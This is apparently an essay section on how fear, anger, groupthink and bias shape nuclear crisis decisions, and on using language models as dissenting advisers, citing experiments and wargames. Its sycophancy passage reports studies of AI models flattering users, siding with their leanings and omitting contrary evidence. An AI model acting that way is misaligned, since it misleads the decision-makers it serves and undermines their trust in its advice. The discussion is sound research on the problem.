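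A week after the exercise, President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that he ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. When he read an intelligence report on the scare the following June, he reportedly called it really scary. Kalanyos suggests in *What Luck Has to Do With It* that lucky escapes like this can make leaders more careful. Able Archer's effect on Reagan is hard to isolate, because in October he had already watched *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, and written that it left him greatly depressed. If fear changed him, it also made his judgment more accurate, because it helped him believe that the Soviets were afraid.

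### The crises missing from the record

Every nuclear crisis that anyone can study ended without nuclear war, so their outcomes are weak evidence of how dangerous they were. McNamara concluded that luck had prevented war in 1962, even though he considered Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro rational.

The missing cases could also hide what fear does. In a hypothetical set of 200 nuclear crises, half have frightened leaders and half have calm ones. Fear leads 80 of the frightened leaders to compromise and 20 to strike first, while only 10 of the calm leaders end up at war, so fear doubles the risk. But if historians could interview only the leaders whose crises ended peacefully, they would meet 80 who believed that fear had saved them and none of the 20 it had led to attack. Blight's witnesses might be right about how fear affected their own crisis, but their accounts could still be a poor guide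 to how it would affect the next one.

The cases of Arkhipov and Petrov present a similar problem. People remember an officer who defied a procedure and turned out to be right, but an officer who kept an incident from becoming dangerous by calmly following a cautious rule would probably go unnoticed. This makes human disobedience look more valuable, compared with a reliable machine, than it may be.

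## Advisory groups, and AI as a dissenting adviser

In October 1962, Kennedy took advice from the Executive Committee, or ExComm. Many of its members had helped him approve the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961, one of the worst decisions of his presidency. About 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed there to overthrow Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis compared the two episodes to find out how such capable people could do so badly together, and his explanation had little to do with fear or anger.

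### Groupthink

Janis defined groupthink as what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. It is most likely when they share values and face a stressful crisis together. They criticize one another's ideas only gently, even in their own thoughts. Janis believed they were protecting their self-esteem and "emotional equanimity", because a shared illusion of safety makes a risky plan less worrying. If he was right, Kennedy's advisers in 1961 were already too comfortable, and making them calmer would not have helped.

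Janis listed eight symptoms:

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's group thought it could hide the American role in the invasion, even after news of the plan leaked |
| Explaining away warnings | In 1964, when someone asked what would happen if six weeks of bombing did not bring North Vietnam to talks, the answer was that another four weeks would |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator William Fulbright told the group his misgivings, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
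| Stereotypes of the enemy | Nobody questioned the CIA's belief that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately |
| Self-censorship | The historian Arthur Schlesinger objected in a memorandum but kept quiet in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence had very different assumptions about the plan without realising it |
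| "Mindguards" who keep out bad news | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and not to push any further |

Janis thought Kennedy had corrected these faults by the time of the missile crisis. He drew nine remedies from that case and from the planning of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. He advised leaders to invite criticism, including of their own views, and not to begin by stating a preference. Separate groups should work on the same question, members should consult trusted staff, and outside experts should challenge the core group. At least one member should play devil's advocate by arguing against the majority. The group should also spend time on the rival's possible intentions, sometimes split into subgroups, and hold a "second-chance" meeting before the final choice. Janis admitted that these steps could take too long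 in a fast-moving crisis, and that outside groups make leaks more likely.

### How the theory has fared

Janis worked from case studies and, according to The Psychologist, apparently considered experiments sterile and artificial. Esser reviewed 11 experiments in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998). They gave little support to the idea that close-knit groups are the problem, which Janis considered the most important part of his theory. In some, members of close-knit groups censored themselves less than other people did.

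The results for leadership were more consistent. Groups with directive leaders generally used less information and considered fewer solutions. In one study, they tended to adopt the solution their leader had announced early, although their members privately agreed with the choice less than members of other groups did with theirs. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

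Esser also describes a study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues examined ten historical decisions. They found that faulty structure and procedure were strongly linked to groupthink, while cohesion and a threatening situation were not. This suggests that unemotional advisers might not fix the problem, because a calm group can still have a domineering leader and no procedure for hearing objections.

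The contrast between 1961 and 1962 has also become less clear. The psychologist Clark McCauley argued that ExComm made two decisions. It first agreed quickly that the missiles called for a tough military response, which he considered groupthink, and then carefully debated what that response should be.

Declassified documents and memoirs suggest that Kennedy judged the Bay of Pigs plan mainly by its political consequences, including the damage to his reputation if he cancelled it. In *Ships in the Night*, Gleijeses (1995) used new documents and interviews to argue that the CIA and the White House had misunderstood each other's assumptions. A dissenter who showed that the landing was militarily weak might have cleared up that misunderstanding, but Kennedy would still have had a political reason to go ahead.

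### What agencies put before a leader

A leader can also go wrong before the advisers meet, because other people have already decided which options to prepare. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) challenged treating a government as a single rational decision-maker. In his organisational model, agencies follow routines and offer leaders plans they have already worked out. In his bureaucratic model, a decision results from bargaining between officials whose advice reflects their jobs.

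The air strike that Kennedy considered in 1962 illustrates the organisational model. Some advisers wanted a small, precise attack on the missiles. The air force proposed a much larger one and would not promise to destroy every missile, partly because its manuals classified such missiles as mobile. Civilian analysts later worked out that moving them would take days. An AI adviser that relied on the air force's classification would probably have repeated the error, even if it reasoned well.

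An adviser's office does not completely determine their advice. McNamara ran the Pentagon but favoured a blockade, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb. Some scholars argue that presidents override bureaucratic interests when the stakes are high enough.

George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed putting these rivalries to use. Under multiple advocacy, officials from different parts of the government argue for different options in a debate that the leader's office manages. The leader has to make sure each serious option has an advocate, compensate for advocates' unequal resources, and correct breakdowns in the process before they affect the choice. Critics doubted that a presidential assistant would have enough influence over powerful departments to run such a debate.

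AI might help with the unequal resources among agencies. A small agency with a capable language model could prepare a detailed case almost as quickly as a large agency. But it would still need access to the large agency's information and somebody willing to present the case to the president.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Many governments could quickly appoint a devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an appointed dissenter works as well as someone who really disagrees. Participants considered a compensation case and read arguments that the researchers had written but attributed to three other people. Two of the three always shared the participant's view that compensation should be low. The third agreed too, argued for high compensation out of conviction, or argued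 for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments but affected people differently. When participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced the devil's advocate had mostly found more support for their original view. The sincere dissenter did more to make people think in new directions. Sincere dissent also did better in a later experiment that measured the number and quality of solutions people proposed, whether or not participants knew what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth adds, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a majority gets much of its power from being unanimous, so even a mistaken dissenter makes it easier for others to speak.

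Dissent also helps groups pool what they know. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better even when nobody favoured the best candidate, and better still when somebody did.

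Assigned dissent can still be useful. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, a structured debate between opposing plans, in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

### Language models as dissenters

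Schlesinger later reproached himself bitterly for keeping quiet about the Bay of Pigs. A language model has no career to protect and no loyalty to a department. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, argue that if software routinely raises objections, no team member has to face the social consequences of doing so. The experiments on this idea have tested ordinary people making everyday decisions.

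In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. An AI system gave each group a recommendation. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of its training data, and it was right on only 37.5 percent of those cases, compared with 62.5 percent of the rest. A separate language model, GPT-3.5, now several generations old, played devil's advocate. It challenged either the group's majority or the AI recommendation, either only at the start or throughout the discussion.

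Only the version that kept challenging the AI recommendation made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was small and came mainly on cases like those in the recommender's training data, which is discouraging for nuclear crises because there is little data on them. Challenging the majority, as a devil's advocate traditionally does, had no clear effect. The most accurate groups also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a leader who judged advisers by how well meetings went might drop a helpful one.

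Rank makes dissent harder. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave group members unequal rank. Each of 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus. Their instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. In some discussions, a language model raised its own counterarguments. In others, it also reworded private messages from the junior and posted them as its own to hide who had objected.

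The groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time. Juniors were more satisfied when the model raised its own counterarguments. When the model passed on the juniors' views, they rated how safe they felt to speak at an average of 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 without AI, because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The options had no correct answer, so the groups did not necessarily decide badly. But anonymity, while protecting the juniors, removed whatever weight their views would have had as a colleague's opinion.

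*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. In the study, 138 groups of three strangers did a hiring task in which, again, nobody could identify the best candidate alone. In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 followed the text chat and either summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members or argued for an alternative, depending on which it rated most useful at the time. It had no access to the candidates' scores. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 percent of groups without the model and 56.5 percent of groups with it, whether it wrote to everyone or privately to each member.

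When GPT-5 addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without it. Participants also liked the shared version more. However, Córdova and colleagues tested the three kinds of help together, so it is unclear how much the devil's advocacy contributed. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members were right, some of the improvement may have come from greater agreement rather than better judgement. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so these groups did not start with the false consensus that Janis feared.

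Nemeth's work suggests why a model might be better at drawing out facts than at arguing the opposing side. People know that a model, like a devil's advocate, has no conviction behind its objections. But if its questions lead a quiet official to reveal a fact, that fact can change the decision regardless of who asked.

### Sycophancy

A language model can tell people what they want to hear even though it has no career to protect. This tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right is called sycophancy. Training can encourage it, because developers reward models for answers that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this with the incentives of courtiers in China's Qin dynasty. It warns that a model which picks up a policymaker's preference could leave out contrary evidence and produce a confirmation that looks objective. A model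 that feels no anger could then still give a furious leader an articulate case for retaliation.

There is good evidence that AI systems tend to side with their users. A study cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that they approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. The effect on decisions is less obvious. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it.

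Even so, the conversations pulled people away from their initial leanings. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and accuracy improved slightly on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had expected the gap to grow. It probably shrank because the AI still mentioned enough facts and objections that people had not considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to be more sycophantic, the 29-point difference rose to 59 points and the conversations no longer detectably narrowed the gap. They also tried the same opening messages on 54 other models and found a similar average level of sycophancy, with no clear rise over time.

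This is good news about ordinary models on ordinary tasks, though a participant leaning towards one investment has much less at stake than a president who has publicly threatened war. The result for the more flattering version also shows how much the instructions matter. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measured how far six models shifted their answers when the wording of a question favoured one side. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the shift moderately and sometimes backfired. Making them work out the answer under the opposite assumption reduced the shift almost to zero, and they still responded to real evidence. McDermott recommends that overconfident people do much the same by explicitly asking themselves why they might be wrong.

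Developers can also change an adviser's character without meaning to. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* that found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable, an episode that *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) mentions.

### Who controls the adviser

Kennedy could listen politely to Fulbright and move on. A leader can do the same with an AI adviser, with even less embarrassment, or have staff rewrite its instructions until it agrees. Firing a cabinet minister attracts attention and may prompt others to resign, but staff can change an AI adviser's instructions without anyone outside the room knowing. The leaders who most need a dissenter are also the least likely to keep one. McDermott points out that personalist rulers, who face few institutional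 limits, choose advisers for loyalty, and these advisers rarely challenge them, sometimes because they fear for their lives.

Agencies can also steer the adviser by choosing which reports to upload, since those reports determine much of what the model can object to. If an intelligence service withholds reports that contradict its own estimate, the model may endorse the estimate, and the leader may mistake this for an independent check.

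A similar false reassurance arises when several ministries use the same model. Suppose that five advisers each judge a rival's intentions correctly 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five agree only about a third of the time, but when they do, they are right in 99.9 percent of cases:

0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.999

If all five are copies of one model with the same information, they are right only 80 percent of the time, but the leader sees five matching reports whether they are right or wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) similarly finds in simulations that advisers with related errors disagree less often than independent ones. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, warn that shared suppliers and model families could cause ministries and allied governments to fail together, and that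 secrecy makes it hard to tell how far this has already gone. Asking one model to play several advisers would not fix this, since the simulated teams in Lamparth and colleagues' study were unrealistically harmonious.

### An arrangement the evidence supports

The experiments support using AI to draw out information and test proposals in front of the whole group, while keeping officials who sincerely disagree. The model should start before the leader announces a preference and ask each official for facts the others may lack. It should then assume each serious option is right and make the best case for it, which leaves less room for flattery than asking the model whether the leader's plan is sound. Agencies would still have to share their evidence directly with one another, so that no single agency controls the model's account of the situation.

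Other safeguards follow from the problems of control, though nobody has tested them in a government. An official who does not answer to the leader's inner circle could keep a record of the model's instructions and of every change to them. A second model from a different developer, using separately collected information, would make agreement between the two more meaningful. Pozniak and Sania searched almost 80,000 research records and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI in foreign policy or a close substitute for it, so any government that adopted such a system would have to learn by using it.

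It would also need time. ExComm had six days to argue before Kennedy announced the blockade. A president warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes, which is too little time to hear from a devil's advocate, whether human or AI.

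## Experiments on how emotion and bias affect the use of force

Psychologists can compare the choices of frightened and angry people, whereas historians can only guess what Kennedy or Khrushchev would have done without fear. The experiments show that fear and anger often affect judgement in opposite ways, which complicates the idea of simply removing emotion.

### Fear and anger

*Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and chose cautiously, while angry people judged them optimistically and took more chances. In one of its four studies, participants imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, with nobody saved if the gamble failed. Fearful people tended to avoid the gamble and angry people were more willing to take it, whether the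 wording emphasised lives saved or lives lost.

Angry people's estimates of risk were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Lerner and Keltner argue that anger makes people feel certain and in control, while fear does the opposite, and that people carry these feelings over into other judgements.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and other colleagues tested the idea on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that fear raised people's estimates of the risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the reverse. Both the emotions the researchers induced and those people already felt had these effects.

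The angry participants probably judged the risk of terrorism more accurately. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people on average put the chance that terrorism would directly affect them within a year at 20 percent, and the chance for the "average American" at 48 percent. Both figures were far too high. But angry people also supported tougher policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), so the people who judged the danger better were also more supportive of force. Baruch Fischhoff, who led a later study with Lerner, warned in Medical News Today (2005) that anger might lead officials to exaggerate the chance that anti-terror programmes would succeed.

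A replication only partly confirmed the original findings. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies with 780 Americans, enough to detect a correlation as weak as about 0.12. They confirmed the pattern for optimism about life events in general, but not for negative events or for willingness to gamble. Those two failures matter most for crisis decisions, because a war is a negative event and starting one is a gamble. They also note that some original results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They did not repeat the study that induced emotions, so their results concern people who are habitually fearful or angry.

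The effect of anger and fear on risk-taking also seems to depend on the source of the risk. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, compared lotteries with games in which the uncertainty came from another person's choice. Angry participants took more risks than fearful ones in the lotteries, but fewer in the games. A ceasefire involves the risk of trusting a rival, and avoiding that risk can prolong a conflict.

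### Arousal and the commitment problem

*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (Renshon, Lee and Tingley, 2017) reports two laboratory experiments on how people handle a rising rival whose promises they cannot rely on. Players bargained while their relative power changed. The researchers measured emotional arousal through the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when people sweat.

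Players rejected more offers when they expected their opponent's power to grow, as the theory predicts. However, more aroused players reacted less to the expected change, so arousal seems to have helped them settle. Similarly, a state in Fearon's model stays at peace if it fails to notice its rival rearming. The result counts somewhat against the view that calmer people fight less, although the players had little at stake and arousal was measured by skin conductance, which cannot distinguish fear from anger.

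### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, studied a more realistic provocation. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing the staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage fell in Katunian territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

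| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew. This suggests that losing a crew made teams more likely to recommend strikes, but seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

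There are two explanations for the difference. The emotional one is that the deaths angered players, which made them willing to take risks. Players who lost a drone joked about it, and one asked where to bury the survivors. On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said "the gloves are off". The instrumental explanation is that an attack that kills Americans is more serious, so preventing another justifies a stronger response. One officer wanted a harsher penalty for shooting down Americans, and others worried about their country's reputation.

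Lin-Greenberg found some evidence for both explanations, but the players mainly discussed instrumental reasons. Even the teams that recommended strikes chose targets that would limit casualties. A calm AI delegate instructed to protect aircrews and deter attacks might therefore have recommended the same strikes. The players may also have felt more anger than they expressed, since military training discourages talk of vengeance.

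In a survey experiment, 158 American officers chose among five responses to the loss of an aircraft, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose a stronger response when the aircraft was crewed than when it was a drone, even if the pilot had been rescued. Grief over a death therefore cannot fully explain the difference, although the danger to the pilot could still have made the officers angry.

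Some real cases fit the pattern. In 2015 Russia publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of a Russian drone, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In 2019, when Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone, President Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

Drones also make confrontations easier to start, because leaders can send them without risking a pilot. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi 2026) reports Lin-Greenberg's view that this leads to more frequent but generally less intense conflict. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two shootdowns in a decade, each with a 10 percent chance of causing serious fighting, while drone patrols lead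 to ten, each with a 3 percent chance. The expected number of serious fights rises from 0.2 to 0.3, even though each shootdown is less dangerous.

### Patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain

Using drones removes one cause of anger but leaves people in charge. Studying people with brain injuries is a more direct, though imperfect, way to test how people make decisions when their own emotions no longer work normally. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) point out in *Risk as Feelings* that most theories of risky choice assume people choose by working out how likely and desirable each outcome is. If these theories were right, someone who lost the usual emotional reactions but kept their intelligence should still choose well.

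In 1994 the neuroscientists Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues tested patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps connect choices with feelings. Players drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but included losses so large that ten cards cost the player $250 overall. The other two paid $50 a card but had smaller losses, so ten cards left the player $250 ahead. Healthy people learned to prefer the $50 decks, while the patients kept returning to the $100 decks.

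In a 1997 experiment, the same group found that healthy players began to sweat before choosing from a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such warning reaction, and some kept choosing the bad decks after working out that they were bad. Damasio concluded that good judgement depends on these bodily signals.

Later experiments weakened that conclusion. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that patients did as well as healthy people if the bad decks no longer started with a run of wins. The injury may therefore make it hard to abandon a choice that used to win, rather than impairing judgement in general.

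Less emotion can improve decisions. In a 2005 experiment by Baba Shiv and colleagues, people decided in each of 20 rounds whether to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that returned either nothing or 2.50 dollars. A bet returned 1.25 dollars on average, so always betting maximized expected earnings. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84 percent of rounds, compared with 58 percent for healthy people, who became more cautious after losing. The patients earned more because the bet was favorable and their indifference to losses kept them betting. No single loss could ruin them, but one could be ruinous in a nuclear crisis.

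The ultimatum game tests a different kind of emotion. One player proposes how to divide 10 dollars, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer. Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found in 2007 that seven patients with ventromedial damage behaved less like this responder than healthy people, rejecting unfair offers more often. People with this injury often have outbursts of anger, which suggests that it disrupts the control of emotion more than it removes emotion. In a 2009 study by Laura Moretti and colleagues, the patients no longer rejected more offers than others when they could see the cash, so they may also have had difficulty valuing money they could not see.

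These patients' cases show that human reasoning suffers when emotional areas of the brain stop working. The cases are weaker evidence about AI, which does not depend on those areas and may be able to weigh losses in another way, though its developers would have to make sure that it did.

### Feeling too little about mass death

Healthy people can also feel too little emotion. Slovic and Lin (2020), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, argue that this is especially dangerous in nuclear decisions. People care strongly about saving one identifiable person, but each additional life adds less to their concern, an effect Slovic calls psychic numbing. Sometimes concern for the whole group falls as the number of victims grows.

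American war plans were expected to kill roughly 15 million people in 1955 and 200 million in 1961. If every life matters equally, the later plan was more than thirteen times as bad. But if a planner's distress grows with the square root of the number of deaths, it would feel less than four times as bad. According to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, whom Slovic and Lin cite, the expected deaths rose because the air force replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs, and nobody had made a new judgement that so many more deaths were necessary.

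Slovic and Lin also describe a "prominence effect". People find it hard to trade one important value against another, so they often choose the option that serves the value that is easiest to defend. In war this is usually national security. Leaders may sincerely care about foreign civilians but hardly think about them once they focus on security. McDermott adds that the need to justify a decision has a similar effect, because leaders can defend enormous violence as protection for their own citizens.

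The historical evidence for numbing is harder to interpret than the laboratory evidence. General Curtis LeMay, who directed the firebombing of Japanese cities, said that killing Japanese people had not bothered him and that he had been concerned with getting the war over. That could reflect numbness, a focus on military goals, or a belief that the bombing would save lives. Slovic and Lin also stress that hatred and propaganda portraying enemies as animals make mass killing easier, so strong emotion can be as dangerous as numbness.

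An AI delegate could weigh deaths in proportion to their number, but only its instructions would determine how much each death counted. Instructions to maximise national security that did not mention foreign civilians would build the prominence effect into every decision.

Slovic and Lin suggest giving one presidential adviser the job of presenting the likely human consequences. They also recall negotiation expert Roger Fisher's more drastic proposal to implant the nuclear launch code near a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill one person before killing millions. Some objected that this would distort the president's judgement, but Fisher's proposal is based on the premise that distance from the victims already distorts it. An AI adviser could produce casualty estimates in seconds, but it might do more to counter numbing by also describing what would happen to a single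 family.

### Overconfidence in laboratory wars and among officials

In 2006, Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues reported a laboratory test of overconfidence. Participants led fictional countries in a computer game about a disputed source of diamonds, and each predicted how they would rank among the 200 players. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100. Those who launched unprovoked attacks had predicted an average rank of about 60, and those who avoided war about 75, so both groups were overconfident. Players with higher expectations tended to perform worse.

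In the wargame, men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Testosterone levels did not explain differences among players of the same sex, and a later randomised trial in men, *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, found no significant effect of the hormone on eight measures, including risk aversion and willingness to compete. It is also unclear whether overconfidence led players to attack, because the researchers did not assign confidence at random. Players who already planned to attack may have predicted a high rank because they expected the attack to work.

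Overconfidence can also bring advantages. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated competition between states and found that overconfident states tended to prosper at the expense of unbiased ones. They attacked more often and so seized more resources, including in wars that cautious states mistakenly avoided. A government with well-calibrated AI advice might therefore be at a disadvantage against an overconfident rival, though this result depends on states gaining from conquest, which they hardly could in a nuclear war.

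Officials seem to be as overconfident as other people. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, who judged the chance that statements about international affairs were true. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. A comparison group of 775 people recruited online was about equally overconfident. Because officials were especially likely to believe false statements, each side in a dispute could easily believe it would win.

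These were quick survey answers rather than considered advice, but a crisis may not allow time for more careful ones. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence, so brief training is an alternative to replacing the official.

Evidence on whether elites differ from the public in other ways is mixed. Lin-Greenberg cites research finding that non-experts behave differently from experts in such exercises, and later work by Joshua Kertzer arguing that scholars have exaggerated the gap. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments partly support both views. An automated nuclear threat made both MPs and the first public sample more cautious, but only the public found it more believable.

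### Do biases favour hawks?

If most biases push leaders towards force, removing them should make leaders more restrained. In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon listed the main biases that psychologists had found over 40 years and concluded that all of them favoured hawks, who are more inclined than doves to distrust rivals and use force. Overconfidence makes victory look likely. People also tend to blame a rival's hostile act on its character instead of its circumstances, and they think less of a proposal when it comes from an enemy.

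People also gamble to avoid a certain loss. Given a choice between losing $890 for sure and a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000, most choose the gamble, even though its average loss is higher, at $900. A leader who is losing a war may keep fighting for the same reason.

Whether biases favor the use of force depends on which biases are counted and on how the leader sees the choice. People usually judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, and they often prefer to leave things as they are. Both tendencies can discourage a first strike. Fear of loss can also discourage one, if the leader regards peace as the starting point and war as the loss. Overconfidence can mislead doves too, as when Neville Chamberlain trusted that he could reach a lasting settlement with Hitler. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledged that hawks are sometimes right, so correcting a hawkish bias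 would not always improve the decision.

Professional forecasts are not always overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which were systematically underconfident. An analyst who is too cautious may understate the chance that an attack or a peace offer will succeed. Working analysts made these forecasts after deliberation, so they are a fairer standard for an AI adviser than officials' first guesses in a survey.

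## Nuclear restraint in human wargames and opinion surveys

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nuclear-armed states have since lost wars to opponents without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Scholars disagree about why these states didn't use their nuclear weapons. Some proposed reasons would also apply to an unemotional machine, but others may depend on human feeling.

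### Four explanations for non-use

The simplest explanation for nuclear restraint is that leaders fear retaliation from a nuclear-armed rival. This fits the long standoff between Washington and Moscow. It explains less well why leaders showed restraint towards countries that could not retaliate, unless those countries had allies that might have retaliated for them.

Nuclear weapons may also have little military use. Guerrillas scattered through a jungle are a poor target, and conventional weapons can destroy most of the targets that matter. Michaels (2024) argues in *Politically unthinkable?* that nuclear weapons are also a poor way for governments to achieve most of their political goals. Russia has not used them in Ukraine despite taking hundreds of thousands of casualties, and the Soviet Union did not use them as it broke up.

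A third group of scholars stresses reputation. A government that used a nuclear weapon could lose allies, trade and support at home, and would set a precedent that others might follow. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), calls this restraint a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo because leaders keep to it largely to protect their reputations.

Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that these drawbacks do not fully explain nuclear restraint. She says a taboo that developed after 1945 made nuclear use seem wrong in itself. Some of her evidence comes from people who resented the taboo. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Dulles plainly saw it as an obstacle, but he seems to have regarded the objection to nuclear use as other people's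 and not his own.

That example shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. A leader who doesn't share the nuclear taboo may still hold back because voters and allies do, and breaking it could damage the leader's reputation. An AI delegate could weigh retaliation, military usefulness and reputation if instructed to. But a taboo keeps an option from being weighed at all, so designers would have to imitate it with a flat prohibition.

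### What American players said

Governments keep most real deliberations about nuclear weapons secret, but they have declassified many records of wargames. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied 26 political-military games that American officials, officers and civilian strategists played between 1958 and 1972. Only some of the imaginary opponents had nuclear weapons. Players used nuclear weapons in just two of the games.

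Pauly also looked at the reasons players gave for holding back. According to a review by Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, players mentioned retaliation in 12 games, the lack of a military need in nine and reputation in eight. They made ethical arguments in three and worried about setting a precedent in one. Taken at face value, this supports the case for unemotional decision-makers, since a calm planner could also give the common reasons.

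Ludvik admires Pauly's study but doubts that it can show which reasons for restraint were enough on their own. Retaliation was the only reason players gave in five games, and lack of military need was the only reason in one. Reputation, ethics and precedent always appeared alongside another reason. Ludvik would also have classified about a quarter of the statements differently or wanted more explanation. In one 1972 game, for example, players said both that they saw no real role for nuclear weapons and that they feared escalation, but Pauly counted only the fear of escalation.

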